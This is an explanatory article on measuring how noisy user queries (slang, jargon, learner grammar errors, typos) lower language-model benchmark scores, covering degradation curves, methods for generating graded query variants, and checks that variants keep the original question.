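# How colloquial wording, jargon and grammatical errors in user queries affect language models: measuring the decline and reading the curves

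## What noisy queries are and what a degradation curve shows

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people know it as a chatbot. Researchers measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They put each question to the model and report the share of correct replies as its score.

Benchmark questions tend to be much tidier than the ones people actually send. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) explain that before a legal test question reaches the model, an expert has put the facts in order, cut the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. They call the resulting score an upper bound, since people without a lawyer often bury the important facts, leave some out and use lay terms. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had typed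 to coding agents (models that edit software on their own) with 1,229 problem statements from two standard benchmarks. About 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

People may write more carelessly to a machine than to a person. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used a language model to grade customer messages on six scales. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher on grammar and 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to a chatbot, but there was no detectable difference in how much useful information they contained. Developers sometimes test chatbots with simulated users, which are language models, but these also write too neatly. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were polite in every conversation and mostly formal, while real people used spoken and formal styles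 about equally.

### Kinds of noise

Noise here means wording that departs from edited standard prose without changing the question. The examples below show one everyday question in a clean form and four noisy ones.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Clean | Can I take ibuprofen if I have high blood pressure? |
| Colloquial wording | is it cool to pop an ibuprofen if ive got high blood pressure |
| Jargon | Any contraindication to PO ibuprofen with HTN? |
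| Grammatical errors | Can I taking ibuprofen if I having the high blood pressure? |
| Typing errors | Can I tkae ibuprofen if I hace high blod pressure? |

Colloquial wording is slang and casual or everyday language used in place of formal or technical terms. Jargon is specialist terms, abbreviations and in-house names that outsiders may not know. In medicine, for example, "PO" means "by mouth" and "HTN" means hypertension (high blood pressure). The jargon version is correct, and a nurse would read it faster than the clean one. Grammatical errors are mistakes such as the wrong verb forms and the needless "the" above. Many come from people who learned English as a second language.

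Typing errors are slips of the fingers, such as swapped letters in "tkae", a neighbouring key in "hace" or a missing letter in "blod". They need separate treatment because models cut text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, point out that one wrong character can break a familiar word into several unrelated pieces. At the same rate of corruption, random character changes disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words did. Results for typing errors are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a misplaced article or a slang verb, where every word is still a real word.

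Missing information is a separate problem from noise, but the two are easy to confuse because real queries tend to have both. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, 88% of real requests stated the problem with little or no further context, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. When seven models worked from realistic requests instead of the original problem statements, they solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average. Changing only the style while keeping the information the same had small effects that varied by model, so most of the 6.4-point loss probably comes from what users leave out.

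Deliberate attacks also fall outside ordinary noise. An attacker tries many edits against a model and keeps whichever does the most damage, so an attack measures something close to the worst case. Someone typing on a phone makes mistakes without regard to which ones the model handles badly. Researchers do not separate the two consistently. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists attacks, rephrased prompts and noisy input as separate dimensions, whereas *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts spelling and grammatical errors under "adversarial robustness", the usual heading for attacks. How the researchers chose their edits is therefore a better guide to the meaning of a study's results than its label.

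### From one question to a curve

The clean query is the original, well-edited question, and it serves as the baseline. A variant is a rewritten version meant to ask the same thing. A perturbation is the procedure that turns the clean query into a variant, such as a few lines of code that swap letters or an instruction to another language model to rewrite the question in slang.

A variant preserves meaning if it asks the same thing as the original query, and the table above has a doubtful case. "Any contraindication" is a stricter question than "can I take". A doctor could answer the first with "none that rules it out, but check with your pharmacist" and the second with "better not" without contradiction.

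The severity level is how much of a perturbation the researcher applies, expressed as a number or a named step. The clean query has ten words, so mistyping one of them ("Can I tkae ibuprofen if I have high blood pressure?") gives a typing-error level of 0.1. The version in the table has three mistyped words, so its level is 0.3. For grammar, a named scale might run from "light", with only "I having" wrong, to "heavy", with an error in every phrase.

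A model may by luck get a question right at severity level 0.3 and wrong at 0.1, so researchers apply the perturbation to hundreds or thousands of clean queries at each level and score each batch. Plotting the scores against severity, for one model and one kind of noise, gives a degradation curve, with the score on clean queries at its left end.

The shape of a degradation curve depends on what its vertical axis measures. Tao and colleagues divide every score by the model's clean score, so all their curves start at 1 and don't show which model scored highest on clean queries. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also has curves that start at 1, but because it uses only questions that each model had answered correctly when clean. These curves cannot rise above 1, because they leave out every question that a model gets wrong when clean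 and right when noisy.

### Shapes a curve can take

On a **flat** curve, the score hardly changes as noise increases, so users can write as they please within the range tested. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four language models to judge whether each of 3,822 passages leaned toward a stereotype, then asked again after adding noise. With typing errors at level 0.3, GPT-5.4 changed 30 neutral verdicts to biased ones. At level 1.0, where the rule damages every word of three letters or more, it changed 36. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, the number of such changes rose from 240 to 403 over the same range. A flat curve is good only if the scores are also high, because a model that guesses among four options will score about 25% however the question is worded.

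In a **steady decline**, each increase in noise lowers the score by roughly the same amount, so tidying a query helps a little at any noise level. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the Qwen models scored around 40 on a set of multilingual maths problems when the text was clean and around 27 at a typing-error rate of 70%. That is an average drop of a little under two points for every ten-point rise in the error rate. The same models were almost unaffected by a 10% error rate on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the curve depends on the task as well as the model.

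A curve that is **flat, then steep** is awkward for users because light errors seem harmless and give no warning of the drop. A clear example comes from outside language models. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested how many wrongly transcribed characters various text classifiers can tolerate in ancient Greek documents. A simple classifier based on how often short stretches of text occur scored 0.845 out of 1 when sorting clean texts into 16 subtypes. It kept at least 90% of that score with up to 10% of characters wrong, then fell to 0.407 at 20% and 0.050 at 30%, barely above the 0.028 baseline.

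Some curves bend the other way, with the first errors lowering the score most. Tao and colleagues fitted exponential decay curves to the scores of nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so software can compare their meanings. The fitted rates imply that the models keep about 86% of their clean score when a tenth of the words are missing, but only about 42% to 57% when random characters replace a tenth of the letters.

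Light noise sometimes appears to improve performance, so the curve rises slightly before it falls. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked student answers. Adding hyphens or paraphrasing the answers left its performance unchanged or slightly better, while typing errors and scanning errors lowered it. Some of these gains may be real, because paraphrasing can improve a clumsy sentence. Many are probably due to chance, since a score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than a one-point rise.

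### How noisy real writing is

Which part of the curve to look at depends on how common non-standard writing is, since a steep drop at the far right matters little if nobody writes that badly. Ryu and colleagues treat level 0.3 as closest to authentic text, partly because of an estimate that roughly a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling.

The estimate comes from *An Analysis of Language in University Students' Text Messages* (Lyddy, Farina and colleagues, 2014), which examined 936 English messages containing 13,391 words. It found non-standard spelling in 25% of the word content, but the most common type was a missing capital letter, and less than 0.2% of the content was unrecoverable. Writing "i" for "I" is a much smaller change than writing "hace" for "have". The 25% figure is therefore evidence that informal writing is common, but much weaker evidence about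 typing errors.

Ryu and colleagues also cite a figure from a 2013 study of social media that needs similar care. About a quarter of the tokens on Twitter were missing from a standard dictionary, but so were 17% of those in edited English, presumably mostly names and rare words. Noise could therefore account for closer to eight percentage points than twenty-five.

Grammar in text messages follows the same pattern. The Conversation's *Text-messaging isn't, like, ruining young people's grammar* describes a sample in which the most common departures from standard grammar were missing capitals and punctuation, missing words that people also drop in speech ("am going out now"), and unconventional punctuation such as "??!!!". Verb agreement errors such as "does they" were less common.

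All of these are messages between people. For queries to a chatbot, *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a question-answering service on WhatsApp, reports that 9% of free-form queries contained spelling errors. This is a share of queries, while the text-message figure is a share of words, so they can't be compared directly. If a quarter of words were misspelled at random, about 94% of ten-word queries would contain at least one misspelling. By the same arithmetic, 9% of queries implies roughly one misspelled word in a hundred. This is a rough estimate from one service, and other groups of users may spell much worse. Still, it suggests that typical typing errors fall well below 0.3, while casual wording, found in 87% of the coding requests above, is close to the norm.

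### Early history

Newer models have replaced every system tested in the 2017 to 2024 studies below, so the results are historical. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017, usually cited as 2018), Belinkov and Bisk drew an early degradation curve by plotting translation quality against the percentage of German words altered. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Swapping two adjacent letters in every word of four or more letters lowered the score of Nematus, a leading German-to-English system, from 34.2 to 3.4. Real human errors, collected from sources such as Wikipedia corrections and learners' writing and inserted into about 40% of the words, lowered it to 10.7. A German speaker read a scrambled passage without trouble. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural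 Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) showed that adding artificial errors to the training text recovered between 20% and 50% of the loss from natural errors.

Large language models have handled noise better than many earlier systems, at least on some tasks. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested models on finding events in noisy Bangla text. Older-style encoder models, which are built to label text rather than write it, did better than generative models on clean input, but their scores fell far more under noise. One small generative model, Gemma 3 4B, lost only 4.0 points.

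Researchers disagreed about how robust the models were. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark also called PromptBench, concluded that large language models are not robust. They searched for damaging edits to the instruction (for example, "decide whether this review is positive") and left the question unchanged. Word substitutions cut scores by an average of 33% relative to the clean instruction, according to the results section, though the introduction gives 39%. Averaged over all attacks, the relative drop ranged from 8% for GPT-4 to 69% for Vicuna, an early open model. The GPT-4 figure is flattering because a direct search against it cost too much, so the researchers reused edits they had found by attacking ChatGPT.

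Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, reached the opposite conclusion, that generative models are quite robust to common errors. They applied random corruptions to text and compared a model's internal representations of the clean and corrupted versions, on a similarity scale where 100 means identical direction. For OpenAI's embedding model, similarity on a set of learner essays was 98 after one type of corruption and still 91 after five. For LLaMa it was only 50 and 32, which already weakens the case for a general conclusion. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one measured lost accuracy under edits chosen to do harm and the other measured similarity under random edits. Similarity is also weak evidence about answers. The corruptions that Singh and colleagues list include replacing words with their antonyms, so high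 similarity can mean that the representation fails to reflect a change in meaning, such as from "safe" to "dangerous".

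## Building question variants at graded levels

To draw a degradation curve, researchers need several versions of the same question, each noisier than the last. The quickest way to get them is to use a program that adds errors to text at a chosen rate. Researchers also apply grammar rules modelled on learners' English, train a small model to make mistakes, ask a large model to rewrite the question, or collect text that people wrote. The choice has a large effect on the curve. In one test described below, the same model scored 39, 16 or 12 on the same maths problems at the same typing-error rate, depending on where the errors came from.

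### Rules with an intensity setting

MulTypo, the generator behind *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, adds typing errors to a text at a rate *r* between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Multiply *r* by the number of words and round the result. This is the number of errors to make, so a ten-word question at *r* = 0.4 gets four.
2. Pick a word at random, favouring long ones. The chance is proportional to the square root of the word's length, which makes a nine-letter word 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one.
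3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter is always safe, and the last is twice as likely to change as the second.
4. Pick an operation. Replacing, deleting and swapping letters each have a 28.25% chance, and inserting one has 15.25%. A replacement is always the next key to the left or right, and a swap only happens between letters that a touch typist types with different hands.
5. Halve the chosen word's weight and repeat until the text has enough errors.

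*r* can be higher than the share of damaged words because a word can take more than one error. At *r* = 0.7, the seven errors in a ten-word question fall on about six different words on average. MulTypo skips digits and number words such as "three", since a damaged number could change the correct answer.

The keyboard rules make the errors look more human. Participants saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a generator that made the same four kinds of error without the keyboard rules. In English, they judged an average of 10 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of the others. In Arabic there was no significant difference. Sentences in every language looked less natural as the error rate rose, so the right-hand end of a typing-error curve shows how models handle text that few people would produce.

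The scores depend on the generator too. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, maths problems in four languages with errors from three sources:

| Source of errors | Score at 10% | Score at 40% | Score at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| Random errors that ignore the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

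The MulTypo curve flattens after 40%, while the Wikipedia curve keeps falling. Realism probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the curves. The Wikipedia list sometimes replaces one real word with another, which can change the question, and MulTypo protects number words, which particularly helps in maths.

MulTypo imitates only the typos people make on physical keyboards. It does not simulate a phone's autocorrect, which can turn a typo into a correctly spelled wrong word, and it does not cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and choosing a character.

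Rules of this kind can also produce informal spelling and poor punctuation. Ryu and colleagues added noise to passages that models were judging for bias, using three basic rules with a shared intensity *p*. The typing rule damages each word of three or more letters with probability *p*. The informality rule removes the apostrophes from contractions, then uses *p* to decide whether to change each word ("u" for "you", "da" for "the", "noonnn" for "noon") and whether to add a filler such as "lol" or "idk". The punctuation rule deletes each mark with probability *p* and sometimes puts the whole text in lower case. They also ran all three in sequence, and informality had to come first because a dictionary that turns "you" into "u" has no entry for "yiu".

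The value of *p* is the chance that a rule attempts a change, so the same *p* alters different amounts of text under different rules. The steps can also be uneven within one rule. The punctuation rule starts using lower case only at *p* = 0.3, so the share of altered words jumps from 2% at 0.1 to 16% at 0.3, then barely rises, to 17% at 0.5. A sudden drop in scores at 0.3 could therefore come from the design of the rule rather than a threshold in the model.

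Comparing two of their rules shows how such details affect the results. The "colloquial" rule matches the informality rule, except that it ends every sentence with a particle such as "lah" (from Singapore English) or "yaar" (from Indian English), whatever the value of *p*. At *p* = 0.1, the colloquial rule changed 407 neutral verdicts to biased ones across four models, while the informality rule, which rarely adds a filler at that level, changed 327. At *p* = 1.0, where the informality rule always adds a filler, each rule changed 513. The constant particles probably raised the left end of the colloquial curve, which made the rest look flatter.

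Severity numbers from different papers need the same care. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), the chance of corrupting each token is the severity α multiplied by a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.4, the maximum severity of 1 would corrupt 40% of tokens, not all of them. The rule deletes whole words as well as mistyping them, so the two kinds of damage can't be separated in its curve. "Punctuation noise" also means different things in different papers. Ryu and colleagues remove punctuation marks, whereas Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, insert random ones, at 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length.

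### Grammar rules tied to learner level and first language

Grammatical errors are harder to generate because a program has to parse a sentence before it can introduce a plausible error. To make a verb disagree with its subject, for example, it must first find the subject. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by writing the rules as instructions for a language model to follow. Their system turns standard American English into 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of ESL-style variation, one for each combination of ten first languages and two proficiency levels.

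The proficiency levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale that runs from A (basic) through B (intermediate) to C (proficient). The system leaves out level C because C is close to native English. To decide what belongs at each level, the researchers used the English Grammar Profile, a list of 1,222 things that learners can do, such as using adjective phrases to modify nouns. A level A sentence should contain nothing that learners manage only at B or C, so the system finds those constructions and removes them.

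To capture the influence of first languages, the researchers ran a grammar checker over learners' essays and kept the errors significantly associated with speakers of each language, about ten per language at each level. For instance, the Japanese list includes missing articles and prepositions, and the Russian list includes verbs that do not agree with their subjects.

A model first replaces advanced words until at most 15% of the words are above the target level, and the researchers discard any question that it cannot simplify enough. The model then goes through the grammar features in random order, using a guideline for each that contains a test and an edit. For missing articles, the test is whether the sentence has a noun that needs "a", "an" or "the", and the edit removes the article. A second model compares the result with the original, and the system keeps the edit only if the meaning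 seems intact. The first model then applies the next feature to the edited sentence.

Because the edits accumulate, a sentence can end up very different from the original. In one maths problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" first became "twice as many car" and then "twice many car Robert". This version passed because the second model was told to disregard missing prepositions.

Trans-EnV's two levels are of limited use as a severity scale. Level A is meant to be the weaker English, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, the Arabic variants averaged 2.65 grammatical features per question at level A and 2.83 at level B. The Spanish variants averaged 3.15 and 3.27. The difference between the levels therefore presumably lies mostly in vocabulary. The amount of grammatical noise depends more on the first language, with French variants having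 only about one feature per question at either level. The two levels also contain different questions, because the vocabulary step kept 85% of MMLU at level B but only 52% at level A.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fixed Trans-EnV at level A, where its changes include word order and verb agreement as well as missing articles, and then applied MulTypo to the output at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They describe the results as synthetic stress tests, not samples of how any group of people writes. Only the typing errors varied in level, which reflects how much easier they are to grade than grammatical errors.

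### Error-injection models trained on corrections

A list of rules covers only the errors someone thought to include. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) learned the errors from data instead. Researchers train grammar correctors on pairs of sentences, one faulty and one corrected. Wang and colleagues reversed the pairs, so a model received the correct sentence and learned to produce the faulty one.

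The researchers controlled severity through the word error rate, which is the number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of words in the original. Changing "the vaccine protects children" to "vaccine protect children" takes one deletion and one replacement in four words, a rate of 50%. The researchers sorted the pairs into four ranges and trained a separate model on each. They did the same for speech-recognition errors, with 80,000 pairs in each range from below 10% up to 30–40%. They then ran every model over the same 1,000 MMLU questions.

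Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are long out of date, so the findings are of historical interest. Grammatical errors did less harm than typing errors or errors from speech recognition and scanned text. Across all the kinds of noise tested, including irrelevant earlier conversation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 2.5% to 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggested that models cope with bad grammar because their training data contains so much of it. There was some support for this idea in real inputs, as GPT-4 detected typing errors, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in more than 40% of 500 messages to a chatbot.

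Word error rate is an awkward scale for grammatical errors. Dropping "the" and dropping "not" each count as one error, though only dropping "not" reverses the meaning. Moving a word counts as two errors, a deletion and an insertion, even if any reader would understand the result. The trained model also can't be set to an exact error rate, so the researcher has to measure the rate in its output.

How realistic the errors are depends on the training pairs. Wang and colleagues used two collections, JFLEG and C4-200M. JFLEG is a small set of learners' sentences with fluent corrections by human editors. C4-200M is far larger, but another error-injection model generated its errors, so a system trained on it learns to reproduce that model's imitations of human errors.

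### Asking a language model to rewrite the question

These methods are little use for producing slang or jargon, which requires knowing what else a person might have said. The usual approach is to give a language model the clean query and an instruction such as "rewrite this in casual language". Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, used GPT-5-mini this way to study systems that search for documents before answering. For each of 3,000 questions, the model wrote a less formal version, a less readable one, one with grammatical errors, one phrased as a statement and one phrased as a command.

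One of Jang and colleagues' questions asked for the child of a film's director. The informal version began "Yo, quick one" and asked about "the kid of the director behind the 1996 flick". It is easy to follow, but it sounds more like someone imitating a casual speaker than a real casual query. The less readable version asked "By whom is the progeny of the director" of the film "constituted?" Reduced readability was intended to reflect how people write in less structured settings, yet hardly anyone would type that into a search box. Language models tend to exaggerate a style when asked for it, so a researcher who wants mild noise may get wording too extreme to be realistic.

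Automatic checks catch some failures. Jang and colleagues ran the ungrammatical versions through LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to confirm that each had at least one error. This check sets no upper limit, so a query with one wrong verb and a query with six both pass. Another common check uses a sentence-embedding model to compare the variant's meaning with the original's, and rejects variants whose similarity falls below a threshold. Heavy slang often scores as dissimilar even when the meaning is the same, so a strict threshold will tend to remove the most colloquial variants and make the top severity level milder than its name implies. The check can also let real changes of meaning through, as the antonym example in the previous section suggests.

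A better way to get graded levels is to measure each rewrite after the model produces it. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses LanguageTool to count errors in spelling, grammar and style, and a language model to score qualities such as vocabulary and coherence from 1 to 4 against a written description. A researcher can then group variants by their measured scores, regardless of the instruction used to generate them.

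Slang and jargon remain difficult to grade because they have no natural unit, unlike typing errors, which can be counted in characters or words. Slang could be measured by the share of words replaced, but many words have no slang equivalent, and a single unfamiliar expression may cause more trouble than five common ones. Casual wording also changes whole phrases, so there may be no one-to-one replacement. Researchers therefore usually settle for two or three named levels, such as "light", "moderate" and "heavy".

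Named levels are more useful when they are defined by numbers. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a test for models that take spoken input, sets the chance of inserting a hesitation filler at 0.1 for "mild", 0.2 for "medium" and 0.35 for "severe", with at most two, four and five fillers respectively. Slang levels could be defined similarly, for example as one casual expression for "light" and three for "heavy", drawn from a fixed list. This would make the levels repeatable, though the second expression might not be exactly as disruptive as the first.

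### One question at three levels

The table below is the author's illustration of three of these methods, not output from the tools. The clean query is "When does the measles vaccine start to protect a child?"

| Method | Level | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors by rule | *r* = 0.1 | When does the measles vaccune start to protect a child? |
| | *r* = 0.4 | When does the measkes vaccune start to protct a chidl? |
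| | *r* = 0.7 | When doea the measkes vaccunme stsrt to protct a chidl? |
| Learner grammar | Articles missing | When does measles vaccine start to protect child? |
| | Verb agreement also wrong | When do measles vaccine start to protect child? |
| | Word order also changed | When measles vaccine do start to protect child? |
| Casual rewriting | Light | When does the measles jab start protecting a kid? |
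| | Moderate | how long til the measles jab kicks in for a kid |
| | Heavy | yo how long b4 the measles jab does its thing for my lil one |

Because the query has ten words, the three levels have one, four and seven typing errors. At the top level, two of the seven errors are in "vaccine", so six words contain errors. Every word keeps its first letter, which helps keep even the worst version readable.

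The grammar levels come from adding one rule at a time, but some questions give a rule nothing to change. The ibuprofen question in the previous section contains no articles, so the first of the three rules would leave it unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that their system often made no changes to very short questions such as "What is 'coring'?" Keeping these questions in the test lowers the average amount of noise, but if the researcher removes them, the remaining questions are longer and more complex than the original set.

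The casual versions differ from the original in meaning as well as tone. "When" could refer to an age or to a delay after the injection, while "how long til" refers only to the delay, which may make the question easier. "Does its thing" is vaguer than "protect", and "my lil one" suggests that the writer is a parent. A model might reasonably give a parent more cautious advice, and a strict grader could mark the change as an error.

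A jargon scale that only counts specialist words ignores how familiar each word is. A clinician might write "Time to seroconversion post-MMR in paeds?" Many parents would recognise "MMR", the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but few would know "seroconversion", the point at which antibodies appear in the blood. The more precise wording also changes the question slightly, because seroconversion is not quite the same as protection.

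### Text that people wrote

Researchers can use errors that people really made instead of imitating them. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built WikiTypo from the edit history of Wikipedia. They compared successive versions of articles and looked for a removed word and an added word that differed by exactly one character. Each pair became a dictionary entry linking a correct word to its misspelling. After inspecting 320,000 pages, they had collected 9,370 entries for English, 15,000 for German and smaller numbers for Spanish, French, Turkish and Hindi.

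To make a noisy test, the researchers replaced words in each sentence with entries from a dictionary of misspellings. The settings allowed changes to 20% of the words in a sentence, up to four words, but the actual share was between 9% and 15%, depending on the language and the test. The dictionary contained so few names that the researchers used artificial keyboard errors for a test of name recognition. The noise lowered the scores of nine models by 2.3 to 4.3 points, averaged over three tasks and six languages. The models were from the generation of BERT, mT5 and BLOOM, which newer systems have replaced.

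Real errors do not always fit the researcher's intended category. One French example in WikiTypo changes "je veux" (I want) to "je veut", a mistake in verb agreement. A German one changes "hören" (hear) to "hörten" (heard), a correctly spelled word in the wrong form. WikiTypo therefore includes some grammatical errors, but only those that involve a single character.

This mixture may explain why WikiTypo misspellings did surprisingly large damage when Alavi and colleagues tested six open-weight models on maths problems. The misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8%, more than any amount of added punctuation they tried and more than a set of typing errors that an attack had selected to do damage. A wrong but real word is harder to repair than an obvious misspelling, because nothing marks it as a mistake.

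Some collections of learners' essays record each writer's proficiency, which provides a natural scale of severity. The main collection behind Trans-EnV has samples at levels A and B from speakers of all ten languages, ranging from about 10,000 samples for Turkish to more than 300,000 for Portuguese. But essays are not questions and have no correct answers, so they are more useful for choosing which errors to generate than for testing models.

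The most direct method is to pay people to write prompts. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. They took 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing and judging the tone of a review. Each writer saw a description of the task and the desired answer, and supplied the missing text. The researchers paid at least €12.11 an hour and checked the results by hand. They removed 162 prompts and 12 whole examples for reasons such as the writer misunderstanding the task or giving away the answer.

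The differences in accuracy were small on tasks with an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o scored 94% with native writers and 93% with non-native ones, and none of the other four models had a gap of more than one point. On the one subjective task, inferring the star rating of a food review, the gap was reversed. GPT-4o scored 84% with non-native writers and 77% with native ones, partly because it read native speakers' reviews as more positive than they had intended. When the researchers told the models which group the writer belonged to, all five did significantly better for native speakers on the objective tasks.

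These results give little information about severity because the study compares two groups without grading the noise within either. All the writers had English at the level of a high-school or university graduate, so the study left out people who struggle most with the language. The writers also supplied some of the content, so differences in grammar are mixed with differences in what they chose to say. This is clearest in the food reviews, since people from different countries may express mild disappointment in very different ways.

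Jang and colleagues kept the content more constant by asking 12 people to rewrite existing questions, collecting two rewrites for each of 600 questions. Unlike the prompts in the other study, each rewrite has a clean query to compare it with, but people looking at a well-written question will probably borrow some of its wording.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Control over severity | Realism | Cost | Coverage |
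|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a rate | Precise and repeatable | Good for typing errors at low rates, poor for slang | Almost nothing | Typing, punctuation and fixed lists of informal spellings |
| Learner grammar rules | Two levels that differ little in grammar | Real learners' errors, applied by a model | About ten hours of computing per benchmark | Ten first languages and 18 dialects |
| Error-injection models | Ranges of word error rate | As good as the training pairs | One model to train per range | Languages with enough corrected text |
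| Rewriting by a language model | Named steps | Fluent but often exaggerated | At least one model call per variant, plus checks | Any style, including slang and jargon |
| Text that people wrote | Little or none | High | Wages and checking by hand | Whoever the writers happen to be |

Question variants with more tightly controlled error levels tend to be less realistic. A rule can produce exactly four errors in every ten-word question, but people do not make errors at a fixed rate. Someone in a hurry may mistype half a sentence and then write the next one perfectly. Questions written by people have this unevenness, but a researcher cannot increase the errors in them by an exact amount, such as 20%.

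For typing errors, a generator such as MulTypo is a sensible default if the levels include low rates. Several studies use settings of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which leave a gap at the low rates where most real queries probably fall. Adding 0.02 and 0.05 would take little extra work, but MulTypo would round 0.02 down to zero errors in a ten-word question, so that rate would need longer texts.

For casual wording and jargon, a practical compromise is to generate variants with a language model and collect a smaller human-written set for comparison. If a model's score on the human set falls between its scores on the "light" and "moderate" variants, researchers have some idea where real users' wording falls on the scale. The levels still have no common unit. Researchers can report that accuracy fell by two points at "light" and five at "heavy", but they can't calculate a meaningful slope for slang or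 tell whether it does more harm than typing errors at the same severity.

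## Checking that the levels are comparable and the question survives

A model's score can fall as noise increases because the model copes badly with noise, because the noisier variants no longer contain the original question, or because the top level is difficult for some other reason. Before interpreting a degradation curve, researchers therefore need to check that each variant preserves the clean query's question and that a step on the scale means roughly the same thing for every kind of noise they compare.

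### How often the question survives

Liu and colleagues, who applied Trans-EnV's learner grammar and MulTypo's typing errors to the same questions, checked a sample of their variants by hand. They drew 45 clean queries from six benchmarks and examined eleven variants of each: eight in ESL style, one per first language, and three with typing errors. Two members of the research team compared every variant with its original and judged whether it kept the overall meaning and whether it kept the information needed to complete the task. A third settled disagreements. A variant counted as preserved only if it met both criteria.

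| Variants | Number checked | Core content preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ESL-style, eight first languages | 45 per language | 60.0% to 73.3% |
| Typing errors, *r* = 0.1 | 45 | 88.3% |
| Typing errors, *r* = 0.4 | 45 | 76.7% |
| Typing errors, *r* = 0.7 | 45 | 63.3% |

Even the best ESL-style setting lost the question more than a quarter of the time, more often than typing errors did at *r* = 0.4. This is probably because readers can repair an obvious misspelling such as "vaccune", but can't recover a missing preposition or a precise word that the rewriting replaced with a simpler one. The variants that the annotators rejected had all passed Trans-EnV's automatic check for changes of meaning.

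With 45 variants per setting, a rate near two thirds has a standard error of about seven points, so the gap between 60.0% and 73.3% is weak evidence that variants for one first language are worse than those for another. The fall from 88.3% to 63.3% as typing errors increase is harder to attribute to chance, especially because the same 45 queries appear at each level.

The share of variants that keep their core content also depends heavily on which questions the researchers pick. Liu and colleagues checked 288 variants that had both learner grammar and typing errors, and found that 91.7%, 79.2% and 70.8% kept their core content at the three typing-error rates. At the lowest typing-error rate, the share is much higher than for learner grammar alone, even though adding typos to a sentence can't restore its meaning. The combined variants came from only 12 clean queries, a different sample from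 the 45, and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results.

### How lost content inflates the decline

Suppose a model scores 90% on clean queries. After rewriting, 70% of the variants still ask the same question, and the model scores 88% on those. The other 30% have lost something essential, and it scores 30% on them, partly by guessing. Its overall score is 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 30 = 70.6%, so the absolute drop is 19.4 points. If the two groups of questions were equally easy when clean, the calculation is:

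measured drop = *q* × (drop on preserved variants) + (1 − *q*) × (drop on damaged variants)

Let *q* be the share of variants that preserve the question. If *q* is 0.7, and the score drops 2 points on the preserved variants and 60 on the damaged ones, the total drop is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 19.4 points. The damaged variants account for 18 of those points. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model is fragile, when noisy wording that preserves the question lowers its score by only 2 points.

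The problem gets worse as severity rises because *q* falls. In the sample that Liu and colleagues checked, the share of damaged questions grew from about 12% at *r* = 0.1 to 37% at *r* = 0.7. Even a model unaffected by spelling would therefore show a steady decline if it could not answer the damaged questions.

Noise is especially likely to change the question in a maths problem, where one wrong digit changes the answer. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA solved 76.5% of a set of maths word problems when the noise came from a list of real misspellings, but only 37% when it came from swapping characters. The list contains no numerals, so it leaves every quantity unchanged, whereas a swap can turn 48 into 84. A model that works out the right answer for 84 is marked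 wrong. The swaps may also have made the words harder to read, so damaged numbers probably don't explain the whole difference.

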